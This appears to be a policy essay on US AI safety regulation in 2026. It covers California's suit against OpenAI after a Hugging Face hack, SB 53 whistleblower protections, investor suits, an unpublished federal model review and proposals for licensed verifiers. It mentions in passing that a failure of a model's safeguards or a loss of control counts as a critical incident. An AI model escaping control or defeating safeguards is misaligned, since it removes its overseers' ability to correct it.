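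Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. The company might add that it admitted in its February safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that it didn't monitor internal use in real time. The state could answer that hardly any customers read such reports.

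The public nuisance claim looks harder to prove. Hugging Face found that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, so Bonta will have to rely heavily on the danger of further attacks.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and California courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after a judge had counted the misleading communications one by one. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is asking for a court order that would make the company change its practices. Such an order could matter more than the money, and it would go beyond SB 53, which provides only for a penalty when a developer breaks its framework.

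California has additional leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a charity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Attorney General Bonta's office negotiated concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

### What employees and investors can do

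Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, ordinary citizens can't sue a company for breaking its framework. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with authority to investigate.

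SB 53's list doesn't include outside evaluators. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research for their reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Other laws might protect them, but SB 53's list wouldn't cover a disclosure made only to METR. If legislators want outside evaluators to find what companies overlook, they could add accredited evaluators to the list.

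Investors can also sue under securities law. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have long been listed, and Anthropic joined them in November. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially misleading statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show intent or recklessness. For example, shareholders could sue if a listed developer falsely said it had tested every model before release and its share price fell when the truth came out.

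Courts often dismiss securities claims based on vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Investors can recover only their own losses, so securities law would do little about a company that endangered many people without harming its shareholders.

### A federal review with unpublished rules

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary review of frontier models before release, in which the government could take up to 30 days to examine each model. The order gave them 60 days to write the rules. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration showed a draft to companies in Washington on 4 August but had no plans to publish it.

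Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the rules. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that a secret process could favour the largest companies, and that Congress needed to see the rules while writing its own. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security.

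There is a case for keeping test questions secret, because companies could train their models on published ones. There is much less reason to hide which models qualify, who reviews them and what happens if a model does badly.

Developers may also hesitate to refuse the voluntary review because of what happened to Anthropic in June. The government effectively took the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available again. Without published rules, outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies equally or whether a review ever changes a release.

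### Proposals for compulsory verification

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026). Licensed private organisations would check whether a developer complies with the law and whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, these verifiers would report violations and imminent threats to the US attorney general and participating states, which could seek penalties or ask a court to intervene. Fathom is enthusiastic about the proposal and has promoted this model for two years.

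The draft counts a failure of a model's safeguards or a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody gets hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify.

The standard for adequacy is less convincing. Safeguards would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A hypothetical model that brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion a year. But it would exceed a risk limit of, say, a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe on that scale by a factor of ten. The people who bear the risk may also not be the ones who benefit.

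The draft includes a section on the "federalization" of state laws regulating model development. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI's June proposals were milder. According to Fathom, they gave the government an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors.

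Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already has METR's evaluators in its offices, so that requirement would add little burden, while a smaller competitor would have to start from scratch. But legislators could exempt smaller companies, as the three states largely do. The waiting period is also an odd thing for an incumbent to want, since it would most affect the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic.

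### Can a company comply by writing a weak framework?

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, argues that legislating too early could entrench bad rules, while legislating too late could leave people exposed. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards, but makes them disclose evidence and develops its ability to check their claims, so that later laws can draw on what it learns. Several of the paper's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but some have a stake in it.

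A company could write a policy that requires very little and then comply with it. For example, its framework might say: "If our chief scientist believes that a model could cause a catastrophe, we will apply appropriate safeguards." In California, this rule arguably describes a threshold and a safeguard, and the company could hardly break it. An Illinois auditor might confirm that the company had followed it. New York's regulator could reject it for lack of detail. The rule would also fall short of the EU's code, because nobody can measure the chief scientist's belief.

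Something like this may already have happened with Anthropic's thin compliance document for SB 53. The size of the penalty doesn't really explain such caution. If a company made 30 checkable promises and had a 5% chance of breaking each one every year, it could expect 1.5 violations a year and at most $1.5 million in penalties, which a large developer would barely notice. Developers are probably more worried about bad publicity and further lawsuits.

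Detailed promises that a company makes outside its SB 53 framework can still have legal force. If the company tells customers that it is following its voluntary policy when it isn't, a state could treat that as deception under consumer-protection law, whatever its framework contains. But this legal risk also discourages companies from making specific promises.

An Illinois Senate bill would make the problem worse. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Cunningham, 2026) would shield developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could then gain legal protection by publishing documents that did little to prevent the harm.

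The objection is a good reason to regulate the content of frameworks, but not to abandon them. Ziosi and colleagues themselves list the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make. Regulators could require every framework to state a measurable threshold for each major danger, the most risk the company will accept, and what it will do if its safeguards fall short. Companies could still choose the figures and methods, but a regulator would need the power to reject bad figures, as the European Commission can. Otherwise, the public could see how much risk a company had decided to take but could not make it take less.
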